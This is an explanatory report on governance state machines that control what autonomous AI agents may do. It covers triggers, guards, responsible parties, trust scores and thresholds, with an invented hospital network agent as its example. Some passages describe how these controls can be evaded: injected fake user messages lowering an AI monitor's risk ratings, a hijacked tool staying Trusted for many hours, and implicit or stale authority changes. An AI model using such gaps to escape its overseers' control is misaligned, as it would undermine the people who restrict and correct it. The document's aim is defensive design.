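# Authority Transitions in Governance State Machines for Autonomous Systems: Triggers, Responsible Parties and Operational Effects

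## Authority states and the transition table

A governance state machine is a written list of the levels of authority an autonomous system may hold and the permitted moves between them, called transitions. An autonomous system is any machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a human deciding each one, such as a driverless car or an AI agent that edits a company's firewall. Its authority rarely stays fixed. Its owners let it do more as they come to trust it, restrict it after a mistake, stop it in an emergency and usually restart it later. A well-specified transition has a trigger that may start it, a named party who is responsible for it, and a definite change in what the system can do.

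Most formal schemes of this kind for AI agents are preprints from 2026 that have had little testing, though the mathematics they use is decades old and quite simple.

### How a finite-state machine works

Picture a coin-operated turnstile. At any moment it is either locked or unlocked, and only two things can happen to it: someone inserts a coin, or someone pushes the arm. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile. A push on an unlocked one lets a person through and locks it again. A push on a locked one does nothing, and neither does a second coin. That is a complete finite-state machine: a finite set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of the two. Mathematicians write the rule as a function, δ: S × Σ → S, where S is the set of states and Σ the set of events. More readably:

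next state = δ(state, event)

δ(locked, coin) = unlocked, and δ(locked, push) = locked. Because the sets of states and inputs are both finite, a designer can write the whole function as a table and a reader can check every line, which is most of its appeal for governance.

A working state machine also needs rules for handling events. W3C (2015), the web standards consortium, published a language for writing state machines as text that includes such rules. When an event arrives, the software takes the first matching transition listed under the current state. A transition may also have a condition that must be true for it to match, and actions that the software performs when it takes the transition. If no transition matches, the software discards the event.

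Ignoring events that the table doesn't list is harmless in a turnstile but dangerous in a system with authority. If an operator orders an agent to stop and the current state has no row for that order, the software discards the order while the operator believes the agent has stopped. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a nine-state machine for the human review of an AI system's decision. Its design is safer because attempting an unlisted transition raises an error.

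### States that describe permission

In a governance state machine, each state describes what the system is permitted to do. These are called authority states, and each is a named condition that fixes which actions the system may take and under whose supervision.

An agent can be idle or busy, healthy or overloaded, without any change in its authority. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting the condition of AI agents, separates activity from authority. Its "lifecycle" dimension includes idle, busy and draining (finishing current work, taking no more), while its "governance" dimension has the values normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy-violation and under-review. The separation is incomplete. Policy-violation records that the agent attempted something forbidden but does not specify what it may do next. "Paused", which means that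 an operator has suspended the agent and it accepts no new work, is a lifecycle value even though it restricts what the agent may do.

*State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) separates states from actions more clearly in its machine for network-security policy. The machine has the states Monitor, Alert and Enforce. Blocking traffic and quarantining a device are actions within Enforce, and Agbedo and Qu say explicitly that they are not additional states. Each action is something the system does once, if its current state allows it.

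A state machine labelled "governance" does not necessarily define an autonomous system's authority. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) formally defines a "governance state machine", but its states, such as Deliberating and Voting, track the progress of a citizens' proposal rather than what any autonomous system may do.

Operating modes cause more trouble in practice, because products give them names that sound like grants of authority. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) covers 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and identifies who could bring each one about under 13 configurations of three AI coding agents. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the same 537 outcomes were reachable in it as in Build mode, because the agent kept its access to the command line. Switching between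 the two changes the mode with no measured change of authority. Switching OpenAI's Codex from the mode that asks the user for approval to Full Access mode raised the number of reachable outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share that the AI assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. That switch is a change of authority state, because the definition includes supervision as well as reach.

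*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts a change to the system as "authority-material" only if recomputing the system's effective authority gives a different result. By that test, a new policy version may count as a transition, but flipping a switch marked Plan may not.

Approving a single action is also different from changing an authority state. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer over AI agents, gives each proposed action its own state machine, which moves from Proposed to Evaluating and then to Permitted, Deferred or Denied. The result does not change the agent's authority state, which persists from one action to the next and determines which actions need this check.

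*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a failure it calls "stale authorization", in which a system acts on a permission after the state that justified it has changed. In its smallest example, two agents transfer money from different accounts of one team. Both permissions depend on the same shared data, so the first transfer can undermine the justification for the second. An approval granted just before an agent lost its authority raises the same problem. Faramesh's rules partly address this problem by requiring a deferred action to be re-evaluated under the current policy and state when its answer arrives.

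### Autonomy levels as a source of states

A designer has to get the list of states from somewhere, and a scale of autonomy levels is the readiest source. Many such scales mix up what a system can do with what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, writing from ExxonMobil, use two scales instead. One rates technical capability from C1 to C5. The other sets the *allowed* autonomy level, from A1 to A5:

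| Level | Human role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | hands on | carry out a bounded task when a person calls it |
| A2 | instructions on | give advice, which people then act on |
| A3 | eyes on | carry out multi-step work under supervision |
| A4 | mind on | pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
| A5 | mind off | make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

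An agent's capability rating sets its maximum authority level, so an agent rated C3 can go no higher than A3. Within that limit, an organization may keep a very capable agent at A2 indefinitely, and may raise or lower its authority without reassessing its capability. This separation is why transitions need a state machine. If authority simply followed capability, it would rise with every new model without anyone deciding whether it should.

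Still, a scale provides only candidate states, not the transitions between them, so it leaves open whether an agent may jump from A2 to A4. It also has no state for a system that someone has switched off. Under the ExxonMobil procedure, an application too risky even for A1 should not go into service without a redesign, but an agent already running needs a state to enter when something goes wrong. Level A3 is also rather broad. It includes actions that a human approves and actions that lack explicit approval but come with a way to limit the harm. Supervision differs between those cases, so they would be better as separate states in a transition table.

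### A hospital network agent

The following example is invented. A hospital runs an AI agent that changes its network access rules, meaning which devices and accounts may reach which systems. In the state called Advise, the agent recommends changes and staff make them. In Act with approval, it makes a change once a person has approved it. In Act alone, it makes changes without asking. In Suspended, it changes nothing. These are the permitted moves:

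```
Advise              →  Act with approval
Act with approval   →  Act alone
Act alone           →  Act with approval
any other state     →  Suspended
Suspended           →  Advise
```

The fourth line stands for three arrows, so the table contains seven of the twelve possible arrows between four states. The five missing arrows are decisions too. Advise does not lead to Act alone, so the agent cannot skip the stage where people review its changes. Suspended leads only to Advise, so after a stop the agent has to work its way up again, however good its record was. No arrow runs directly from Act with approval to Advise, so a hospital that wants to make this change has to suspend the agent first. This is awkward and may be a mistake, but it is easy to see in a five-line table.

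The setting also shows why states need to be chosen carefully. Zheng and colleagues classify an agent that commits code to a repository as reversible and one that sends control commands to a chemical process as irreversible. An engineer can restore a network rule in seconds, much like reverting a code commit, but this does not undo the effects of the minutes when a ward's monitor could not reach its server.

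### The six-field row

An arrow gives only a start and an end. The function δ adds the event. For authority a row needs rather more:

source state | trigger | guard | responsible party | target state | operational effect

The trigger is the event that starts the transition, such as an order, a measurement, an expired timer or a failure. The guard is a condition that must hold when the trigger arrives; otherwise the software blocks the transition. The responsible party is the person, role or body accountable for the transition. Software may carry out the transition under a standing rule, as in designs that demote an agent when a trust score crosses a threshold, but someone is then accountable for the rule. The operational effect is what changes in practice, such as permissions, credentials, running tasks, physical behaviour or duties to notify.

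Five of these fields are standard in software engineering. UML, the standard diagram notation for software, labels an arrow as trigger [guard] / action. This syntax appears in *notation for statemachine transitions omitted from spec* (2004), an issue record from OMG, the consortium that maintains UML. A copy of the UML specification at the University of Ottawa adds that a guard should have no side effects, so checking whether an agent qualifies for promotion should not change anything. IBM's *States, regions, and transitions* lists trigger, guard and effect as the parts of a transition, all of them optional. W3C's language has fields for the event, the condition, the target and the actions. None of these sources includes a field for the responsible party, presumably because ordinary software behaves the same way whoever raised the event.

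Montenegro's full governance table also leaves out a responsible party. It has columns for the current state, the triggering event and the next state. A proposal moves from Validating to Voting when someone confirms that it complies with the constitution, but the row does not specify who.

Some designs do better at identifying who is responsible for a transition. In the transition list of *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing economies of AI agents, an "Override Panel" may abort a mission from any state, and a mission in degraded operation resumes only when a human adjudicator authorizes it. An outage of more than 30 minutes triggers degraded operation automatically, and the row for that transition lists no responsible party. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) assigns responsibility in a separate matrix of activities and roles, where three roles may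 perform the emergency stop and one is accountable for it. This works as long as somebody keeps the matrix consistent with the transitions.

If a field is blank, software fills it with a default, and W3C's rules define several of these defaults. A transition with no event fires whenever its condition is true, so authority changes at a time nobody chose. A transition with no condition fires on the event alone, so an order to promote the agent takes effect regardless of the evidence about its performance. A transition with no target leaves the state unchanged but still runs the attached actions. If one of those actions widens the agent's permissions, the state's label no longer matches the agent's authority.

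A transition with no specified source state can be made from any state. This is appropriate for an emergency stop but a serious flaw in a grant of authority, because an order to "act alone" with no source state would move the hospital's agent directly out of Suspended.

With no operational effect, a transition may change a word on a dashboard and nothing else. OpenCode's Plan mode comes close to that.

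Leaving the responsible party blank causes problems later, when someone asks who made the change. Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scripted scenarios twice, once through a simulated operator's procedure and once through their state machine. On a test of whether the log named an actor and pointed to evidence, the operator's procedure scored 0.694 (25 of 36 scenarios) and the state machine 0.972 (35 of 36). No real operators took part, the security products were simulated, and the scoring rules differed between the two arms, so some of the gap may come from the design of the comparison. The experiment shows what can go missing from a record, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a working security team.

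### Implicit and ambiguous transitions

Even when the table is complete, authority can change in practice without a row in the table or a decision by anyone. This is an *implicit transition*. Suppose the hospital's night staff, facing sixty requests an hour, begin to approve everything unread. The agent is officially in Act with approval, but in practice it acts alone, with no trigger or guard for the change. An agent can also lose authority in practice. For example, when its credentials expire, it can no longer do much of what it is permitted to do. In the vocabulary of Gosmar and colleagues, its health value is then "auth-error", while its governance value may still be normal.

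An *ambiguous transition* is a change of authority whose trigger, responsible party or effect those involved understand differently, although they all know that something changed. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's agent "pauses" it for maintenance, meaning that it will take no new requests. The hospital's network team takes "paused" to mean Suspended and assumes the agent can no longer change the rules, but a batch of changes from ten minutes earlier is still running. Gosmar and colleagues cite this sort of confusion as a reason for a shared standard, since different teams now use the same status word to mean different things.

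Rewording a row in the transition table can fix an ambiguous transition, but an implicit transition has no row. The only way to find one is to compare the documented authority with the authority used in practice, roughly as Chen and colleagues did for coding agents.

### One machine or several

The system described so far has one state at a time, but real systems have several conditions that vary independently. A single machine needs a state for every combination of these conditions, so the number of states grows quickly. The Agent Status Protocol has 12 lifecycle values, 9 health values and 5 governance values, which would require 540 states in one machine but only 26 in total across three machines running in parallel.

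Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, builds the parallel version on purpose and rejects a single global machine. The thing it governs is a fixed version of a component: a prompt, a tool, an agent. Each version has a lifecycle state, which runs from Draft through Validated, Approved, Released and Deprecated to Archived, and each step along it is an explicit governance decision. Alongside it stand a quality state (did this version pass its checks?), an assurance state (is the evidence complete?) and an impact state (has a change elsewhere affected it?). A function then combines the four into an eligibility state, which settles whether the version may go into operational use:

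eligibility = f(lifecycle, quality, assurance, impact)

A separate record shows whether a particular copy is running, waiting or has failed, which keeps activity distinct from permission. Each organization supplies its own f.

This lets a designer add a fifth condition without redrawing the other four, but permission is now calculated, so it can change when nobody has decided to change it. If an engineer edits a prompt, the agent and the workflow that depend on it receive the impact state "Propagated", and the strictest of ACM's policies may restrict their eligibility until someone reassesses them. The restriction may well be right, but it is unclear whether the engineer or the policy's author answers for it. Unless a row in the transition table covers the case, the restriction is an implicit transition, even though the system is well designed. ACM's published evaluation does not settle the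 matter, because it tests whether configurations from three agent frameworks yield consistent governance results, not whether the people in charge can keep track of an agent's authority.

ACM's lifecycle could not replace the hospital's four states because it runs only one way. A Released version can never return to Approved, but the hospital must be able to move its agent from Act alone back to Act with approval when problems arise. A workable arrangement keeps the authority states in one small machine and tracks other conditions separately as sources of triggers. A failed quality check then triggers a row in the transition table that names the responsible party, rather than changing the agent's authority by itself.

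## What may trigger a transition

Seven kinds of event are suitable triggers in a transition table. They reach the system by different routes, so people can forge or overlook them in different ways. The guard on each row must therefore compensate for the weaknesses of that row's trigger.

| Trigger | Observation | How people can forge or miss it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human order | a command from someone entitled to give it | a thief uses the operator's login; the order arrives over a dead channel or in a state with no row for it | proof of the sender's identity and role |
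| Measured threshold | a number from logs or sensors, such as an error rate | whoever writes the logs can shade them; a fault may not affect the number | enough data, and persistence over time |
| Timer | elapsed time | someone resets the clock; the process that runs it crashes | a clock outside the system's control |
| Component failure | an error report or, more often, silence | a cut cable imitates a failure; a broken part may go on sending healthy signals | a short fixed wait, after which silence counts as failure |
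| Change to the system | a new version of a model, prompt or tool | a supplier updates a hosted model without telling its customers | a comparison of the running version with the tested one |
| Expiry of evidence | a test report passes its end date or stops applying | someone backdates a report; nobody looks at the date | a check of date and scope whenever the system relies on the report |
| Outside legal order | a document from a court or regulator | an impostor sends it; it sits unread in an inbox | confirmation of its origin and scope |

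The right guard also depends on whether the transition reduces or expands the agent's authority. A forged stop order deprives the hospital of its agent for a while, but a forged promotion gives an intruder an agent that can rewrite network rules without approval. A stop order should therefore require only proof of who sent it, while a promotion should also require evidence about the agent. The drawback is that stop orders become easy to abuse, and someone could send them repeatedly to overload the hospital's staff with manual work.

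Legal orders differ from the other triggers because they are written in prose, and someone has to match them to a row of the table. If a court tells the hospital to stop using its agent, the match is an ordinary stop order. If a regulator rules that staff must make every change themselves, the nearest state is Advise, which the agent can reach only through Suspended, even though nothing has gone wrong.

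### Separate thresholds and dwell times

A single cut-off tends to make a system switch back and forth between states. Suppose an agent may act alone while its error rate is below 2%, and the rate varies between 1.9% and 2.1%. Its authority then changes several times a day, and staff lose track of it. Thermostats avoid this problem through hysteresis, which means they turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

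*Human–AI Handovers* (2026) applies the idea to authority that moves back and forth within a single decision, in a framework called Dynamic Authority Reversal. It has four states:

- Human-Leader: the human decides and the AI advises.
- AI-Leader: the AI carries out its own proposal unless a human monitor overrides it within a set time.
- Co-Leadership: neither can act without the other, and a written protocol settles disagreements.
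- Mutual Override: either side has called a halt.

The framework has four classes of trigger. Only one, "data superiority", gives the AI more authority. It occurs when the AI has beaten a baseline, such as human accuracy, by a set margin for long enough, for instance by 0.05 over 100 consecutive decisions. The other three return authority to the human or halt the process. They occur when the case calls for judgment the AI may lack, when the estimated harm exceeds a limit, or when a legal, professional or organizational rule applies.

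In the framework's example of hysteresis, the AI takes the lead when its accuracy advantage over the human reaches 0.07 and loses the lead when that advantage drops to 0.03. If human accuracy is 0.85, the AI needs an accuracy of 0.92 to take the lead and keeps it until its accuracy falls to 0.88. At 0.90, whoever already leads keeps the lead.

Timers can also delay or trigger transitions. A minimum dwell time holds the system in a state before the next transition may fire, so that a brief disturbance can pass. A maximum dwell time forces a decision when a state has lasted too long. The framework includes only a maximum dwell time, which it calls a safe-exit timer. When it runs out, perhaps at the end of a shift, a human must review the arrangement. An expiry timer applies to a particular grant of authority, so permission to act alone until Friday ends on Friday even if no one remembers to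 revoke it. None of these timers should raise an agent's authority by itself, because the passage of time is not evidence that the agent has performed well.

In the paper's radiology example, an audit of 500 routine chest X-rays finds the AI 8% more accurate than the radiologists when its confidence exceeds 0.95, so in such cases its diagnosis stands unless a radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. If a detector flags a patient unlike those in the training data, the diagnosis halts and a radiologist takes over. The exit threshold is hard to apply because once the AI leads, radiologists no longer diagnose those X-rays independently, and the department stops collecting the human baseline against which it should measure the AI. It would have to keep sending some X-rays to radiologists without the AI's answer.

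The framework is conceptual. It proposes ten hypotheses but does not test them. One is that a wider gap between thresholds reduces flapping until it starts to delay justified reversals. A committee in each organization is left to choose the numbers.

### A trust machine with its thresholds filled in

A more concrete design comes from Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*. They work at Ericsson, and their subject is mobile networks in which one supplier's AI agent calls another supplier's software tool, for example one that recommends antenna settings. If the tool goes wrong, its own supplier may restrict it while the other supplier's agents, unaware of this, go on using it. The design therefore gives every tool a public trust state and a score from 0 to 100:

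score = max(0, 100 − Σ wᵢpᵢ)

Each pᵢ is a penalty between 0 and 100, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The penalties are for drifting from approved settings, touching equipment outside the tool's declared scope, harming network performance, giving inconsistent recommendations and causing recent anomalies. In the paper's example, a faulty update gives the antenna tool a drift penalty of 60 with weight 0.3, which lowers the score by 18 points. A fall in network performance takes off 10 more and an anomaly 3, which leaves the score at 69.

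A tool in Learning is new and under observation, though it may already make changes. Trusted tools have full privileges, and so do Monitored ones, which the operator watches more closely. Restricted tools can only read. Revoked tools can do nothing, and Deregistered ones have left the network for good. The default values give ten transitions:

| Transition | Trigger | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Learning → Trusted | learning complete, fewer than 2 anomalies | at least 7 days since the tool arrived |
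| Learning → Monitored | non-critical anomalies | more than 5 anomalies |
| Learning → Revoked | critical violation | severity is critical |
| Trusted → Monitored | anomaly | score below 70 |
| Monitored → Restricted | repeated anomalies or policy breach | score below 50, and 24 hours in Monitored |
| Restricted → Revoked | continued violation or operator's decision | score below 20, and 4 hours in Restricted |
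| Revoked → Deregistered | operator's confirmation | all sessions over |
| Monitored → Trusted | period free of anomalies | 14 clean days, and score at least 80 |
| Restricted → Monitored | successful re-verification | operator's approval, and score at least 70 |
| Revoked → Restricted | request for readmission | operator's approval, and root cause addressed |

The entry and exit thresholds differ throughout. A tool leaves Trusted when its score falls below 70 and needs 80 to return. It enters Restricted below 50 and needs 70 to leave. If the score recovers during a dwell time, the software cancels the pending demotion. Each further revocation doubles the observation period before a tool can be Trusted again, up to eight times the original seven days.

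Writing out every row also reveals a mistake in the transition rules. A new tool with three anomalies has too many to become Trusted and too few to become Monitored, so it stays in Learning indefinitely. A new tool with six anomalies, however, moves to Monitored and can then become Trusted after 14 clean days and a good score.

### A sudden failure in a Trusted tool

The table has no row from Trusted to Revoked, a move that Sharma and colleagues explicitly ban. The ban gives operators time to step in and prevents a passing disturbance, such as a dip in performance during planned maintenance, from cutting off a useful tool. This is reasonable when deterioration is slow and noisy.

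Suppose an attacker takes over the antenna tool while its score is 100 and starts writing harmful settings to the network. With the default weights, a single penalty removes at most 30 points, and the software counts only the largest of the penalties it traces to the same action on the same equipment. One harmful change to one piece of equipment therefore leaves the score at 70 or higher, and the tool stays Trusted because the guard requires a score below 70.

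If more harmful changes bring the score down to 5, the tool moves only to Monitored, because it can move only one state at a time, however far its score has fallen. It can still change the network for another 24 hours, which allows 2,880 more calls at the simulation's rate of two calls a minute. It then spends four hours in Restricted, so the shortest ordinary path from Trusted to Revoked takes 28 hours.

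The operator's decision is a trigger only in the row from Restricted to Revoked, where the score and the four-hour wait also apply. The software discards an order to revoke a Trusted tool because the order matches no row, so an operator who sees what is happening can't simply order the tool to stop.

When an operator edits the trust policy, the software re-evaluates every tool under it and ignores the dwell times, so a tool with a score of 5 passes through the remaining states to Revoked at once. Editing the policy is in effect the emergency stop, but the log gives the reason as "PolicyReconfiguration", which is of little help to an investigator.

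The other suppliers' agents have some protection, since they receive a notice when the tool becomes Monitored and can stop calling it, as one does immediately in the paper's example. But this depends on every customer reacting, and it leaves the tool's own permissions unchanged. It is also odd that a critical violation can move a new tool straight from Learning to Revoked, while there is no such row for a Trusted tool, which can do at least as much harm. Adding a row from Trusted or Monitored to Revoked would fix this. An operator's stop order or a critical violation would trigger the transition, with no score or dwell time required by the guard. The existing gradual path could still be used for gradual evidence.

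Sharma and colleagues' evaluation doesn't cover a single catastrophic event, since each fault in the main simulation lowered a tool's score by only 10 to 30 points. They report no unnecessary revocations, but they count only revocations of tools scoring above the restriction threshold, and the guards already prevent those. In their separate test of the penalty rules, 1.8% of tools wrongly reached the Revoked state. They leave deliberate manipulation of the score for future work, although they acknowledge that suppliers have a motive to exaggerate faults in a competitor's tools and play down faults in their own.

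### Sums and vetoes

Adding evidence into a single score can let good results on four measures offset a disastrous result on the fifth. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes "Runtime Assurance Contracts", which use gates instead. A gate is a mandatory check whose result is passed, failed or unknown. The agent may act only if every applicable gate has passed, so an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does.

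For contrast, Zabolotnii cites an example from a software vendor's documentation, in which a message is quarantined when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password scores only 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.38 if the other two risks are zero, so it gets through. Setting the limit low enough for any one serious risk to reach it would solve the problem, but the sum would then work as a set of separate vetoes.

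A failed gate also determines what may happen next, so it works as a trigger:

- If the action lies outside the agent's allowed bounds, the system escalates to a human, defers the action or stops.
- If the component is not eligible for the task, the system switches to another component or stops.
- If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the system defers or stops. It never treats a missing reviewer as approval.
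- If an earlier failure remains unresolved, the system retries, escalates or stops.

An action can also fail a gate because it relies on stale information. An agent preparing a medication order from an out-of-date list has to refresh the list and try again. A gate on declared scope would block the antenna tool's first change to forbidden equipment, whatever its score.

Attackers can also manipulate scores by inserting fake user messages. Zabolotnii cites a test of a system that halts a tool call when an AI monitor rates its risk at 3 out of 10 or higher. A fake message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs. A gate that relied on the same monitor would be no harder to fool, so at least some gates need evidence that cannot be written by the agent or through its inputs.

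### When the system changes

Evidence can also stop being relevant even if no one has tampered with it. Suppose the hospital accepted a test report on its agent in March and the supplier replaced the underlying model in May. The report is still genuine and hasn't expired, but it describes the agent that ran on the old model.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) deals with this by asking two questions about each piece of evidence:

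evidence counts = valid now AND applicable to the present system and conditions

The March report is still valid, but if its results depended on the old model, it no longer applies to the updated agent. In that case, it no longer supports the claim that the agent is reliable, and the authority based on that claim needs a new justification. ACCA derives the authority again from the evidence that still counts, under the owner's current policy and within a ceiling the owner has set. The agent may keep the same authority if other evidence is sufficient or the old tests explicitly covered this kind of update. The owner can't assume that authority carries over just because the agent has the same name and login.

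An organization can respond by restricting the agent to making recommendations or working in a sandbox until it passes new tests, or by keeping only the permissions whose evidence still applies. The first option is simpler. The second interrupts less work but requires a record of which tests each permission depends on.

A change in conditions can trigger a transition even if the agent stays the same. In ACCA's main example, a trading agent has passed its tests in calm markets, but a market shock then removes the basis for letting it trade alone. The hospital would be in a similar position after merging its network with another hospital's. Many changes don't affect an agent's authority, though. For example, a shortage of money in a trading account may make an order impossible without changing what the agent is authorized to do.

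Some agents also change without a new release or version number, because they write to their own memory, acquire skills or rewrite their prompts as they work. ACCA treats these changes as possible triggers, but it finds the affected evidence through dependencies declared in advance, and it describes detecting unknown changes as an open research problem. Its published tests cover scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system.

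### False alarms

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms if it runs often enough. Take a monitor that checks an agent once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of its checks:

1,440 checks a day × 0.001 = 1.44 false triggers a day

If every alarm suspends the agent, false alarms will make it unavailable to the hospital more than once a day, and staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off. If the guard instead requires three alarms in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in succession is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which means about one false trigger in 1,900 years.

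Requiring three alarms in a row delays the transition. With one check a minute, the third alarm comes at least two minutes after the first, and the delay is much longer with a weak detector. If a monitor detects a real fault on only half its checks, a single alarm takes 2 checks on average and three in a row take 14. An agent that makes sixty changes an hour would make twelve more changes, on average, during the extra 12 checks.

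Assuming independence is also optimistic, because false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as maintenance work or a miscalibrated sensor. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The day's 1.44 false alarms then form 0.72 runs on average, a quarter of which reach three alarms, so the guard fails about once every five or six days. Two detectors that work in different ways would help more than repeated readings from one.

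A problem in one system can also trigger a transition in another that depends on it. In the tool-trust design, a tool loses points when another tool it depends on has a problem. In simulations with the default settings, Sharma and colleagues found that this caught 91.7% of the tools that had degraded, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted had not degraded.

It makes sense to vary the guard with the severity of the event. ACCA suggests that a minor anomaly may need to recur or be confirmed by a second source before it affects authority, while one severe and credible observation can justify acting at once.

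### The hospital agent's triggers

The hospital can now fill in two more fields of its table. The numbers are as invented as the hospital.

| Transition | Trigger | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Advise → Act with approval | accepted test report | the report covers the model, prompts and tools now running |
| Act with approval → Act alone | 30 days without a reversed change | at least 150 changes, same model throughout, and staff have checked a random sample |
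| Act alone → Act with approval | error rate above 2% in an hour | at least 50 changes; in a quiet hour, count back to the last 50 |
| any other state → Suspended | stop order or lost monitoring | proof of identity for an order; three missed signals for lost monitoring |
| Suspended → Advise | completed incident review | cause on record and monitoring restored |

The requirement is 150 changes because an agent that gets 2% of its changes wrong has a 0.98¹⁵⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of making that many without an error. A clean record of that length is therefore fair evidence that the agent's true error rate is below the level at which it would lose its authority again. This holds only if staff notice errors and reverse them. The night staff who approve everything unread would record no errors in a month even if the agent made some, so the guard requires a random sample.

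A rule that allows no reversals for 30 days is harder to meet the more changes an agent makes. An agent that makes five changes a day would need 150 in a row without a reversal, while one that makes sixty an hour would need 43,200. Hardly any agent would qualify at that volume, so a busy hospital should set a permitted reversal rate instead.

An hourly error-rate limit can trigger a transition by chance when the agent is working acceptably. Suppose the limit is 2% and the agent makes sixty changes an hour with a true error rate of 0.5%. Two errors in an hour exceed the limit, and this happens in nearly 4% of hours, or almost once a day. Requiring two bad hours in a row cuts these false triggers to about one a month, but leaves a failing agent acting alone for another hour.

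The trigger column does not list model updates. After an update, the agent should return to Advise until it passes new tests, because it reached Act with approval based on a test report that may no longer apply. Adding model updates to the row from Act alone to Act with approval would therefore not restrict the agent enough. The need for new tests and the regulator's ruling are together reason enough for the hospital to add a direct arrow from Act with approval to Advise.

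## Who may authorize a transition

The hospital's table still has no responsible parties. Writing a job title in each row would not be enough, because the word "responsible" merges five roles. Someone requests a transition, someone authorizes it, a person or a program carries it out, someone answers for it afterwards, and certain people must be told. Two of the hospital's transitions divide up like this:

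| Role | Act with approval → Act alone | Act alone → Act with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | a team leader with too many approvals to sign | the monitor that counts errors |
| Authorizes | the head of network security | the head, in advance, by signing a rule |
| Carries out | the permission software | the permission software |
| Answers afterwards | the head | the head |
| Must be told | duty engineers, clinical safety officer, wards | the same people |

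The responsible party in a transition table is the one who answers for the transition afterwards. The people who request, authorize, carry out and announce the transition also need to be named. If the team leader both requests and authorizes a promotion, nobody else has checked the request. If the engineers who carry out a transition also have to answer for it, they take the blame for correctly applying someone else's rule. The duty to announce the transition is the easiest to forget, because neglecting it causes no problem until a ward relies on the old arrangement.

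*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a Chinese security company, divides power over an action more finely, into nine kinds: proposal, authorization, approval, command, policy decision, policy update, veto, execution and evidence. Authorization means that a rule permits the request, while approval means that someone has affirmed this particular request. A policy decision applies a policy, and a policy update changes it. Evidence is the power to produce, keep, suppress or officially endorse the record of what happened, and it is risky to leave all of that with the person who has to answer for the transition. The paper describes what people are able to do and leaves moral responsibility aside, so an organization has to assign separately who answers for an action afterwards.

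The Agent Status Protocol has a similar gap. In one arrangement that Gosmar and colleagues describe, "Sentinel Agents" monitor messages between other agents and raise alerts. A "Coordinator Agent" decides whether to quarantine the suspect agent and can have an orchestrator enforce the decision, while dashboards and other software receive the new state. Each event can record its source, such as the agent itself, a guardrail (a component that screens what agents do) or an operator. However, the protocol defines an operator as a human or software acting on a human's behalf, such as an autoscaler, so an entry marked "operator" does not show whether a person made the decision. To identify the responsible person, a deployment must keep its own list of who is responsible for each operator credential.

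### Software that acts under a standing rule

When software carries out a transition, the named person who adopted its standing rule is responsible for the result. The software records which version of the rule it applied and notifies this person, the rule's owner. If the transition was a mistake, the owner answers for it first and has to find out what went wrong. The owner is at fault if the threshold was badly chosen. If the software misapplied a good rule or the monitor supplied a false number, the people who maintain the faulty component are responsible for that failure.

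In *AgentCity*, a component called the Guardian measures how far an agent has strayed from its usual behaviour and freezes suspect work without waiting for a human. Only humans may set the threshold for a freeze, so the automatic decision traces back to a human one, and agents cannot loosen the standard applied to them.

Decisions are much harder to trace in the scheme that *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes for high-stakes AI systems. Its escalation table gives an example trigger and a response for each of four levels, from Low to Critical. At the Critical level, the response is to block or suspend the system until it is stable and has passed a reassessment. Alsayed does not specify who orders this, either in that table or in the companion table of deployment states, which range from Deployable to Blocked Deployment. Alsayed writes that the escalation states should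 not automate decisions independently of human oversight, but does not assign that oversight to any role.

Someone nevertheless has a lot of power in this scheme, because the deployment states draw on a score:

score = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

FDI measures how far different fairness metrics disagree about the system. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between demographic groups in false positive and false negative rates, and TSZ measures how sharply the disagreement changes when the decision threshold moves. For one facial recognition model, the terms in brackets come to 0.32, 0.70, 0.31 and 0.58. Alsayed gives it a score of 0.48 and the state Escalated Governance. Because the four weights add up to 1, other weights could produce any score from 0.31 to 0.70 from the same measurements. A retrained version of the model scored 0.71 and received the milder state Restricted.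 Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences whether the system stays in use. Alsayed chose them by judgement rather than calibration, which is reasonable in a first proposal. In an organization, a named owner would have to sign them.

A standing rule can remain in place after its owner leaves. If the head of network security leaves, for example, a rule that gives the agent more authority should lapse until a successor adopts it. A rule that restricts the agent should stay in force, because letting it lapse would expand the agent's authority without anyone deciding to.

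### Many may restrict, few may expand

Governance rules often deliberately make it easier to restrict a system than to expand what it does, either by letting more parties restrict it or by requiring less proof from them. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for economic transactions by AI agents, the human in charge can freeze any agent at any time with a command, but a critical policy change requires biometric authentication by someone physically present at the device. Gosmar and colleagues propose rules under which an agent, a guardrail or an operator may put the agent into a restricted governance state. The agent cannot lift a restriction set by a guardrail or an operator, because their entry takes precedence over its own.

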